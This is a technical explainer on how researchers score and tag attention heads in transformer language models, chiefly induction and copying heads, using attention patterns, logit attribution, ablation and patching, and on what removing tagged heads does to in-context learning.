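# Scores for identifying induction, copy-suppression, retrieval and safety-critical attention heads

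## What an attention head does and what a score can measure

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the position where the model is making a prediction. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, or 144 in total. Larger models can have thousands. Some heads have a recognisable function. For example, one head finds the last place where the current word occurred and repeats what came next, while another carries a fact from the middle of a long document to the answer. Researchers label heads by function by scoring every head in the model and tagging those that score high enough. They then use the tags to choose which heads to delete, amplify or retrain. How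 reliably a tag guides that choice depends on which part of the head's work the score measured.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each position. Each layer has an attention part, where several heads work side by side, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results to it, so the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Information stays in the stream unless a later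 component cancels it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, so only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore prefer to measure a component's effect by the change in the gap between the right answer's logit and a wrong answer's. Because the stream is a sum, a component can easily add a fixed amount to that gap. Probabilities are a less steady unit, because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

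### One head's computation

Write x_j for the residual stream vector at position j. To produce its output at position i, a head does the following:

1. It computes a query from the current position, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key from every position up to and including the current one, k_j = W_K x_j.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies softmax. The results are the attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1.
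3. It computes a value vector for each position, v_j = W_V x_j, and adds these up in proportion to the attention weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. It multiplies the sum by its output weights, h_i = W_O r_i, and adds h_i to the residual stream at position i.

The four weight matrices form two pairs. W_Q and W_K together determine where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. With the attention weights held fixed, a source token's effect on the output depends only on the OV circuit. Two heads can therefore have identical attention patterns even though one raises the logit of the token it attends to and the other lowers it.

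Standard code carries out step 4 for all the heads in a layer at once. It joins their results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix, the output projection. In GPT-2 small, twelve results of 64 numbers each make a vector of 768, and the projection returns another 768. Each head's W_O is one block of the large matrix, so the output is exactly the sum of twelve separate head outputs. But each of the 768 output numbers can contain a contribution from all twelve heads, so no slice of the output belongs to a single head. Huang (2026) concludes in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that isolating a head requires intervening on its 64 numbers at the projection's input, because zeroing a slice of the output removes a mixture of heads.

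### Evidence from attention patterns

Scores for tagging heads are based on where a head attends, how its output or weights affect the logits, and how the model behaves when a researcher removes or replaces that output. Attention is the easiest to measure. A researcher writes a text in which the type of head being sought should attend to one particular position, runs the model once, and measures how much each head attends to that position.

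A score based on attention measures only the QK half of the head. Suppose a prompt says early on that a door code starts with 7, and the prompt's last words are "the code starts with". At the last position, a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the earlier 7. But its OV circuit passes on only the fact that the token is a digit, and raises the logits of all ten digits by 0.5. The score would rank this head near the top, although the head doesn't help the model choose 7 over any other digit.

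Real models have heads with a similar mismatch. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) describes how a token can receive a large attention weight but add almost nothing to the output because its transformed vector is close to zero. In BERT, an older language model, separator tokens receive very large weights, yet changing those weights does not affect the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues explain that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position when nothing in the text matches the pattern they respond to. The researchers plot attention multiplied by the length of the value vector, which makes the resting positions look fainter.

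The direction of value vectors matters as well as their length, because vectors that point in different directions can cancel. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) split a token's contribution to an attention layer's output into three factors: the attention weight, the length of the token's projected value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in contributions among tokens after the first, but under 6% when the first token was included. Attention multiplied by the cosine accounted for 83% among tokens after the first. They also masked the tokens that each of four measures ranked highest or lowest in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and raw attention was the worst guide to which tokens mattered.

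### Evidence from logits

Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output h_i by the unembedding matrix to measure how much the head adds to each token's logit. A variant that requires no input text multiplies the token embeddings, the OV circuit and the unembedding together. This gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, where each entry shows how much attending to one token would raise the logit of another. With 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, so scores usually condense it, for instance to its diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. The table does not show whether the head ever attends to those tokens in practice.

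Both versions follow only the direct path from the head to the output, but many heads affect the output through other components. For example, the heads that continue repeated patterns depend on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token one position forward. This earlier head may add almost nothing directly to the correct token's logit, even though the later head can't find its target without it. Direct attribution can also credit a head with an effect that never reaches the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this in a four-layer model, where later components erase what a first-layer head wrote.

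### Evidence from ablation and patching

Interventions avoid this problem because researchers change the head and then run the rest of the model. They commonly replace the head's output in one of four ways.

Zero ablation, the simplest kind to code, sets the head's result to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside the network. If a head always writes a constant component that later layers rely on, zeroing removes that as well. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damage, notes that a zeroed activation is usually unlike anything that occurs in training, so some of the harm may come from the unusual activation rather than the loss of the head's function.

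Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some dataset. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this deletes whatever varies across the dataset and preserves whatever is constant. The choice of dataset therefore changes what the ablation removes. For example, if every prompt is an English question about capital cities, the part of the output that encodes "English question" survives.

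Uniform-attention ablation disables only the QK circuit. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) multiply a head's query or key weights by a tiny number, which pushes all its dot products towards zero. Softmax then gives each of the i positions so far the same weight, 1/i. The value and output weights are unchanged, so the head still writes an equal blend of those positions. Comparing the ablated head with the intact one therefore isolates the head's ability to select. Zhou and colleagues also try shrinking the value weights, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged and is close to zero ablation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the same uniform weights but calls the procedure mean ablation.

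Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from another run of the model. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher saves the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", then overwrites one component's output with the saved version during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the logit of "Rome" falls relative to that of "Paris", the original output was necessary for the answer. Patching the Colosseum output into the Louvre run instead tests whether that output is sufficient to restore "Rome". The two tests can disagree when more than one head is involved. If either of two heads can do the job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the job needs both, corrupting one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela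 Merkel" for "Joe Biden" before "is the leader of" will find the heads that track the person, but miss any that establish that the answer should be a country.

All of these interventions can understate a head's importance, because other components may offset its loss. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the logit gap between the names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by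 any score that considers heads one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure how much each head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. This measure ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that uses only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components are inactive until another component is ablated. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and gradually vary a component's signal. The dose, λ, runs from the signal's normal value (+1) through the midpoint of the pair (0) to its value on the other prompt (−1). A later component's contribution is linear in the dose, E(λ) = own + γλ. If γ is negative, the later component already opposed the signal in the intact model, and ablating the signal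 only removes that opposition. On a true-or-false task in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The line holds only between −1 and +1, and the tests cover two narrow tasks. The result still complicates any ranking of heads by ablation effect, because the dose left by zero or mean ablation depends on the data, so two ablated heads may have lost quite different amounts of signal.

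Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or how the prompt is corrupted could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. Accuracy is an especially coarse metric, since a head can shift the logits a good deal without changing which token ranks highest.

### What a tag is

A tag means that a head passed a threshold, under a particular formula, on a particular test set. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the definition covers both attention and logits, a head like the one in the door-code example would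 fail. Both properties come in degrees, so someone has to choose the cut-off. Many studies rank heads instead of using a fixed cut-off, but a list of the top ten then contains ten heads even if only two heads in the model, or none, perform the function.

Changing the test set can change the list too, because a head may do different things on different texts. A single head may also be the wrong unit to score. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. The substitute had 100,000 simple features, each of which could draw on several heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well. They also found signs that where information moves and what information moves are coupled, even though the QK and OV circuits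 have separate weights. They present these results as preliminary, but if the results hold up, some functions can't be assigned to a single head.

### The edits that tags are meant to guide

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the field's shift from looking at attention maps, to ablation, to deliberate control of a model's behaviour. Four kinds of edit recur, and each requires a head's label to be correct about something different.

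Removal permanently deletes a head, either to shrink the model or to disable a behaviour. It disables a behaviour only if the head is necessary for it and no backup can take over. Rescaling multiplies a head's output by a constant. A factor above 1 amplifies the output, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative factor reverses it. The OV circuit matters most for rescaling, because doubling the output of a head that writes nothing useful doesn't help. Steering adds a chosen vector to the output of selected heads, or to the residual stream, while the model runs. It needs both a direction and a location, and most head scores supply only the location. Selective training updates the weights of the tagged heads and freezes the rest, or does the reverse to protect the tagged heads. It requires heads where new training can change the behaviour, a property that neither attention patterns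 nor ablations measure directly.

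## Prefix-matching and copying scores for induction heads

Induction heads continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A occurs again, an induction head raises the logit of B, a rule written as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, these heads promote "sat". The rule works for any A and B, so it doesn't rely on a memorised table of common word pairs. Most later studies of these heads use one or both of the tests that Olsson and colleagues designed. The prefix-matching test measures where a head attends, and the copying test measures what it writes.

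### The two-head circuit

One head can't apply the rule alone. To get from the second A to B, it must give B a high attention weight because of the token that stands before B. But an attention weight depends only on the residual stream vectors at the two positions involved, and at the start of the model the vector at B holds no information about B's neighbours. An earlier head has to bring that information there, which is why models with a single layer have no induction heads. The circuit works in three steps:

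1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from B to the position just before it, and writes the identity of A into the residual stream at B.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes its query from A. Its key at B comes partly from what the previous-token head wrote, so that key also encodes A. Query and key match, and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads B's own identity from the same position and raises B's logit.

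Elhage and colleagues call the second step K-composition because one head's output enters another head's keys. They measure its strength from the weights alone, as ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖), where W_QK is the later head's combined query-key matrix, W_OV is the earlier head's combined output-value matrix, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. They then subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

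If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, and the head attends to the first position in the text by default. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also describes the head as alternating between the first token and the token after the current token's previous occurrence.

A second route is possible in models such as GPT-2, which add position information to the residual stream. An earlier head can find the first A and pass on its position, and the induction head can then attend to the next position. This changes the induction head's queries instead of its keys. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for both routes in *Interpretability in the Wild*, their study of how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences. They found that two previous-token heads affected the answer through the induction heads' keys, but they found no significant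 effect through the queries.

Even in very small models, the literal rule describes only part of what an induction head does. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating the head. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unrecovered.

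### The prefix-matching score

To compute the score, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones in the vocabulary. They write the sequence out four times in a row, put a start-of-sequence token in front and run the model on it. For each token in a repeated copy, they record how much the head attends to the tokens that came directly after earlier occurrences of that token, called the induction targets. The score is the average of these attention weights over ten such texts.

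A shorter example is the sequence A B C D A B C D, with positions numbered from 1. Its period T, the length before it repeats, is 4. The token at position i in the second copy first appeared at i − T, so its induction target is the next position, i − T + 1. Position 5 (the second A) should attend to position 2 (B), position 6 to position 3, and position 7 to position 4. If the head gives these targets attention weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, its score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.70.

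The last position needs a decision. By the same formula, position 8 (the second D) should attend to position 5, because A came after the first D. That is a valid target, although it lies in the second copy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, leave it out. They write the score as

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

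where N is the period and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. With the 1,000-token sequences they use, one position more or less makes no difference.

The offset distinguishes induction heads from duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token, and from previous-token heads, which attend one position back whether or not the text repeats.

| Kind of head | Target of position i | Target of position 6 (second B) in A B C D A B C D |
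|---|---|---|
| Induction | i − T + 1 | position 3 (C) |
| Duplicate-token | i − T | position 2 (B) |
| Previous-token | i − 1 | position 5 (A) |

Wang and colleagues describe a circuit that contains all three kinds of head. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", and the previous-token heads attend from "went" to the first "John". A score computed one position off would identify the wrong kind of head. A very short period can also confuse two kinds. In A B A B the period is 2, so i − T + 1 equals i − 1, and a previous-token head gets a perfect induction score. Periods of 25 tokens or more keep the offsets well apart. Olsson and colleagues also give each head a previous-token score, which is its average attention from position i to position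 i − 1 on a text from the training data.

The wording in their paper can lead to an off-by-one mistake. The paper defines prefix matching as attention to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current token, and it describes the test in terms of tokens that "preceded" the current token in earlier repeats. Both phrases describe the token before the earlier copy, at i − T − 1, but the correct target is the token after that copy, at i − T + 1. Under the paper's wording, position 6 in the example would have to attend to the first A, and a perfect induction head would score about zero. The paper's next sentence correctly describes the target as the token that induction would predict. According to the change log, the original text had the correct phrase, "preceded by the current token", and the researchers replaced it in September 2022 because they thought it was an error.

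Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, an openly available model with 66 billion parameters. Their published pseudo-code measures attention to the position just after each earlier copy of the current token. They used 100 random sequences, with lengths from 25 to 223 tokens because OPT-66B accepts texts much longer than 100 tokens.

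In a text made of four copies of a sequence, each token in the last copy has three earlier copies and so three induction targets. Bansal and colleagues' code adds up the attention on all the targets and divides by the number of positions, so a head that attends only to induction targets scores 1. A literal reading of Olsson and colleagues' description would instead average over every pair of position and target. Tokens in the second, third and fourth copies have one, two and three targets respectively, so the total attention from every three positions would be divided by six, and the same head would score only 0.5.

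Other researchers avoid the problem by repeating the sequence only once. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use the version in TransformerLens, a widely used software library for studying model internals. It repeats 50 random tokens once, which leaves one target per position. They average over 1,000 such texts and scale the result from 0 to 1.

### Random tokens and the start token

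On ordinary text, a plain copying head can look like an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, and then copy it. Suppose a story mentions "Harry Potter" and later repeats "Harry". Such a head attends to "Potter" because "Potter" often follows "Harry" in the training data, and would do so even if the story had only mentioned "Mrs Potter". In a random sequence, the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence is no more plausible than any other, so a head can only find it by matching what came before.

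Bansal and colleagues also exclude the 4% most common and the 4% least common tokens, and they never draw the same token twice within a sequence. A token drawn twice would have two different successors, and attention to either would be correct.

Using random text also limits what the score can detect. Olsson and colleagues observe that some induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. When every token in the sequence is unique, a head that matches one token and a head that matches three nearly always attend to the same place, so their scores hardly differ. The test also contains no approximate matches, so a head that handled only those would score low. Olsson and colleagues give examples of heads that copy literal sequences and also help with translation, where they match a word to its counterpart in another language.

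Heads that pass the test also behave the same way on real prose. Tom Lieberum applied the same criteria to public models and examined their attention on a long Harry Potter prompt that repeats its first paragraph. In one head of GPT-2 XL and one of GPT-Neo-2.7B, nearly every token in the repetition attended to the token that had followed it in the original paragraph.

The start-of-sequence token affects these scores because induction heads attend to the first position when nothing matches, and during training that position usually holds a special token. Olsson and colleagues report that without the token, some heads that matched prefixes on real data scored anomalously low on the test sequences. They included it in the prefix-matching test but mistakenly left it out of the copying test, so their published copying scores may be too low for some induction heads. Anyone repeating the copying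 test should include the token, after checking that the model's software doesn't already insert one.

### The copying score

The copying test starts from a single sequence of 25 random tokens, without the repeats. At each position, Olsson and colleagues take these steps:

1. They compute the head's direct effect on every logit, by direct logit attribution.
2. They subtract the mean effect.
3. They set all negative values to zero, so that only the logits the head raises still count.
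4. They divide the value for the token the head attends to by the total for all the tokens in the sample.
5. They rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1 and average over ten sequences.

Suppose a sample has only four tokens and the head attends to the second. The head's direct effects on the four tokens' logits are 2, 4, 1 and −3. Subtracting their mean of 1 gives 1, 3, 0 and −4, and replacing the negative value with 0 leaves 1, 3, 0 and 0. The attended token's share of the total is 3/4. Rescaling shares from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 gives a score of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

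The published description is ambiguous about the last step. It gives the ratio's range before rescaling as 0 to 0.5, whereas a plain share runs from 0 to 1. The maximum would be 0.5 if the denominator counted the attended token twice, once by itself and once among all the tokens. In the example, the ratio would then be 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43, and rescaling from 0–0.5 to −1–1 would give a score of 0.71 instead of 0.5. The two versions rank heads in the same order on a single position, but a cut-off chosen for one would not suit the other.

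Bansal and colleagues changed several details. They count only the token with the highest attention weight as attended, and compare it only with tokens up to the current position. They apply softmax to the logits before subtracting the mean, and they don't rescale the result. Their copying scores therefore range from 0 to 1 and are not directly comparable with those of Olsson and colleagues.

A low copying score can have several causes. If a head writes something unrelated to the tokens in the sample, the attended token's share will be around 1/25, which the plain rescaling turns into −0.92. If a head strongly lowers the logit of the token it attends to, step 3 discards that effect, so the share is 0 and the score is −1. These scores are almost the same, so a negative score isn't evidence of suppression. Detecting suppression requires a test that keeps the sign of the effect. Like all direct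 attribution, this score also misses indirect effects, which copying scores based on patching can capture.

The unrepeated sequence is another weakness for finding induction heads. With no earlier copy to match, an induction head has no target, so its score depends on what it writes from whichever position it attends to, often the first. The missing start token therefore matters more here than it would in a text with repeats.

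### Checks against the weights

Both scores measure how a head behaves on particular texts. In models without feed-forward layers, researchers can also calculate from the weights what a head would do with any token, and Olsson and colleagues used such models to check the scores.

To measure copying, they used the table described earlier, which shows how attending to each token changes each logit. An eigenvector of this table is a weighted mix of tokens that multiplication by the table only scales, by a number called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mix raises the logits of the same mix, which is a form of copying. The check divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. For example, eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or 0.67. A head whose eigenvalues are all positive gets 1, and a head with random weights gets about 0 because its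 positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. The table for a head that passes on only 64 numbers has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, however large the table is.

In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that this ratio correlated well with the copying score. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the measure, caution that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and this table of effects:

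| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on logit 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Effect on logit 2 | 2 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 1, the maximum. Yet attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit. The eigenvalues sum to the same total as the diagonal entries (here −1 + 4 = 3), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

These measures may also miss some kinds of copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. A head that copies "plural" would raise the logits of many plural words, so the attended word's share of the total increase could be small.

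Olsson and colleagues check a head for prefix matching by analysing the two-head circuit. They first measure how much each earlier head attends to the previous token on an example text. For each earlier head, they then compute a matrix that combines two paths: one from a token's embedding through the earlier head's OV circuit into the keys of the head being checked, and one directly from the current token's embedding into that head's queries. They sum these matrices, weighting each by the earlier head's previous-token attention, and take the trace (the sum of the diagonal). A large positive trace means that the head being checked favours positions where the preceding token is the same as the current one.

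The trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score in the small models. It is undefined for first-layer heads, since no earlier head feeds into them, and it measures only the effect of earlier heads on a head's keys. A head that performed induction through its queries could therefore have a high prefix-matching score and a low trace.

Elhage and colleagues had earlier plotted the heads of a two-layer model by the positivity of their QK and OV eigenvalues. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive. They considered whether this result was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their unusually strong K-composition, and the QK axis is computed from the same composition. They argued that strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, and that K-composition does not imply a positive OV circuit.

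No one has made an equally direct check in a large model. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that feed-forward layers make the weights of large models much harder to analyse, which is why they define induction heads by behaviour. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) call the heads they tag in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B "behavioral" induction heads, and treat the prefix-matching score as a proxy for a mechanism they have not verified.

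### A copying test for names

Wang and colleagues measured copying without using the head's attention, to test whether the name movers, which write "Mary" in the Mary-and-John sentences, copy names in general. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, after the first feed-forward layer, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which simulates a head that attends only to the name. They then applied the final normalisation and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which it was.

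All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with under 20% for an average head. Guessing would put a given name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries, so even an average head copies names far more often than chance. Because the test fixes the attention, a resting position or missing start token can't distort the score. But the test depends on rank, so it doesn't measure how much the head adds to the logit in a real sentence. It also covers only names, so a head could pass it without copying verbs or numbers.

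The name movers copy almost perfectly, but they are not induction heads. An induction head at the final "to" would attend to the token after the earlier "to". In these sentences that token is the "the" in "the store", so induction would predict "the". The name movers attend to "Mary" because other heads reduce their attention to the repeated name.

### Why a tag needs both scores

Copying alone is too common to identify an induction head. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive OV eigenvalues, a sign of copying, even though a one-layer model can't contain induction heads.

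Bansal and colleagues found a similar imbalance in OPT-66B. Few heads had high prefix-matching scores, and nearly all of those were from layer 31 of 64 upwards. More heads had high copying scores, mostly from layer 41 upwards, but few scored high on both. They then compared the scores with each head's importance for 14 language tasks, such as answering science questions and resolving pronouns. They used gradients to estimate importance, measured as how sensitive the model's loss was to the head's output.

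They totaled the prefix-matching and copying scores separately across all heads, then tracked how much of each total remained as they removed heads from least to most important. Most of the prefix-matching total remained after they removed the first 20% of heads, and it began to fall steeply only after 40%. The copying total fell quickly and steadily from the start. The least important heads therefore accounted for little of the prefix-matching total but much of the copying total. A researcher who tagged heads by copying score alone would include many that matter little for these tasks.

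Crosbie and Shutova cite this result as their reason to drop the copying test and identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. They argue that if copying is widespread, a copying test adds little to a score that already picks out the right heads. This argument works only if heads that match prefixes nearly always copy as well. Olsson and colleagues' data partly support that assumption, because heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially when their prefix-matching scores were among the highest. But the pattern was less clear in their full-size models than in their small ones, and a correlation allows exceptions. For example, a head could attend to the induction target and then suppress it, and its prefix-matching score would be just as high.

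A head can also match prefixes for a purpose other than predicting the next token. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", but predicting "went" there doesn't help with the task. Wang and colleagues found that later heads instead use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" has occurred twice and to locate its first occurrence. These heads are labelled induction heads, but they don't contribute to this task through the copying that the label implies.

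### Cut-offs

Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset of heads that score well above chance, but no natural cutoff for which heads count as induction heads. Later researchers have either selected the top-ranked heads or set a fixed score threshold.

Yin and Steinhardt tag the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score. They chose a small percentage to separate the heads that perform induction from a long tail of heads that don't. The figure comes from earlier work on function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task shown in a prompt. Their 12 models have between 48 and 1,200 heads, so they tag about one head in the smallest and 24 in the largest. This treats the proportion of induction heads as the same in every model. The percentage also affects which other kinds of head are tagged. In most of the models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for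 induction, so a 2% cut-off excludes most of them, while a 10% cut-off would include many.

Crosbie and Shutova describe a score of 0.3 or more as a sign of some specialisation in prefix matching. They measured each head's score on 50 random tokens repeated four times, and averaged over five such sequences. About 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, or roughly 30, reached 0.3, and the highest scores were around 0.98. The 0.3 threshold is nearly 20 times the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text (about 0.016), but a head can reach it with 70% of its attention elsewhere. To select heads for removal, they used ranks instead of this threshold, taking the top 1% and the top 3%.

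A fixed cut-off can also miss heads that a causal test finds. Wang and colleagues identified two "fuzzy" induction heads in GPT-2 small by tracing which heads influenced the answer. One gave the induction target more attention than any other token except the start token, but the weight was below 0.1. They measured this weight on the Mary-and-John sentences, not random text, but a cut-off of 0.3 on the same sentences would have excluded the head.

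Fixed cut-offs also carry over poorly from one study to another. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and means of 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.45 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.54 for Mistral-7B. If only 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads reach 0.3, the mean over all its heads can't exceed about 0.32, even if those 3% score 1 and all the others fall just short of 0.3. Differences between the two Llama models are unlikely to explain this, because they are closely related and have the same number of heads. The longer text doesn't explain it either, because a head without a preference would score lower on 2,000 tokens than on 200. Whatever the cause, a cut-off of 0.3 would probably tag most of Llama-3.1-8B's heads on Bajaj and colleagues' scale, but it tags only about 30 of Llama-3-8B's heads on Crosbie and Shutova's.

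Ranks are safer when the scales differ, provided both versions of the test put the heads in roughly the same order. Anyone who reports a fixed cut-off should also give the sequence length, the number of repeats, how multiple targets are treated, and the score of a head with uniform attention.

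## What removing induction-tagged heads does

How much removing induction-tagged heads damages in-context learning depends heavily on the task and on what else those heads do. In-context learning is a language model's ability to use its prompt to do a task or predict text better, without any change to its weights. For example, a model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" may continue with "small". Induction heads were at first the leading explanation for this ability. If that were right, the induction tag would pick out the heads a model most needs for learning from examples. Researchers have tested this by removing tagged heads.

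### Early evidence

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text. They compared the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, at the 50th and 500th tokens. The gap grew at about the point in training when induction heads appeared. In small attention-only models, removing these heads reduced the gap.

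Crosbie and Shutova instead used few-shot prompts, which show some solved examples before the question. In one task, the examples label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if its letters are random. In another, "Foo" and "Bar" stand for two kinds of word pair, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession. The labels are arbitrary, so without examples the models get about half the answers right. Crosbie and Shutova mean-ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, using averages over ordinary English text, and did the same to random heads from the same layers for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt.

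| Model and task | Intact model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

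In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. Removing them also reduced how much ten examples raised the model's accuracy, compared with none, on ordinary classification tasks. This gain fell by 63.8% on judging whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% when random heads were removed. On a sentiment task it fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, however, the effect differed little between tagged and random heads.

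Removing a head also removes anything else it does, so Crosbie and Shutova ran a second experiment in which they left the heads in place and blocked only part of their attention. In the letter tasks, they stopped the heads from attending to the labels, colons and line breaks that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, not far above the 59.7% for full removal. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% lowered accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% for full removal.

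These heads depend on what they read at those positions, but the experiment doesn't show what they do with it. A head has to read the labels whether it copies one of them to the answer or uses them to infer the task.

Accuracy near 50% can also hide errors that fall mostly on one class. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, ran similar tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy separately for sequences with and without a pattern. Removing the top 3% of heads (31 heads) lowered accuracy on patterned sequences by 53 to 77 percentage points across five tasks and raised it on sequences without a pattern by 3 to 38 points. The model had mostly stopped recognising patterns and leaned towards the "no pattern" label. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to incoherent output, which removing heads sometimes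 caused, because any answer other than the right label counted as wrong.

In another test, removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced looping, where a model gets stuck repeating phrases. Removing random heads also reduced looping, but by less, and removing more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of it back.

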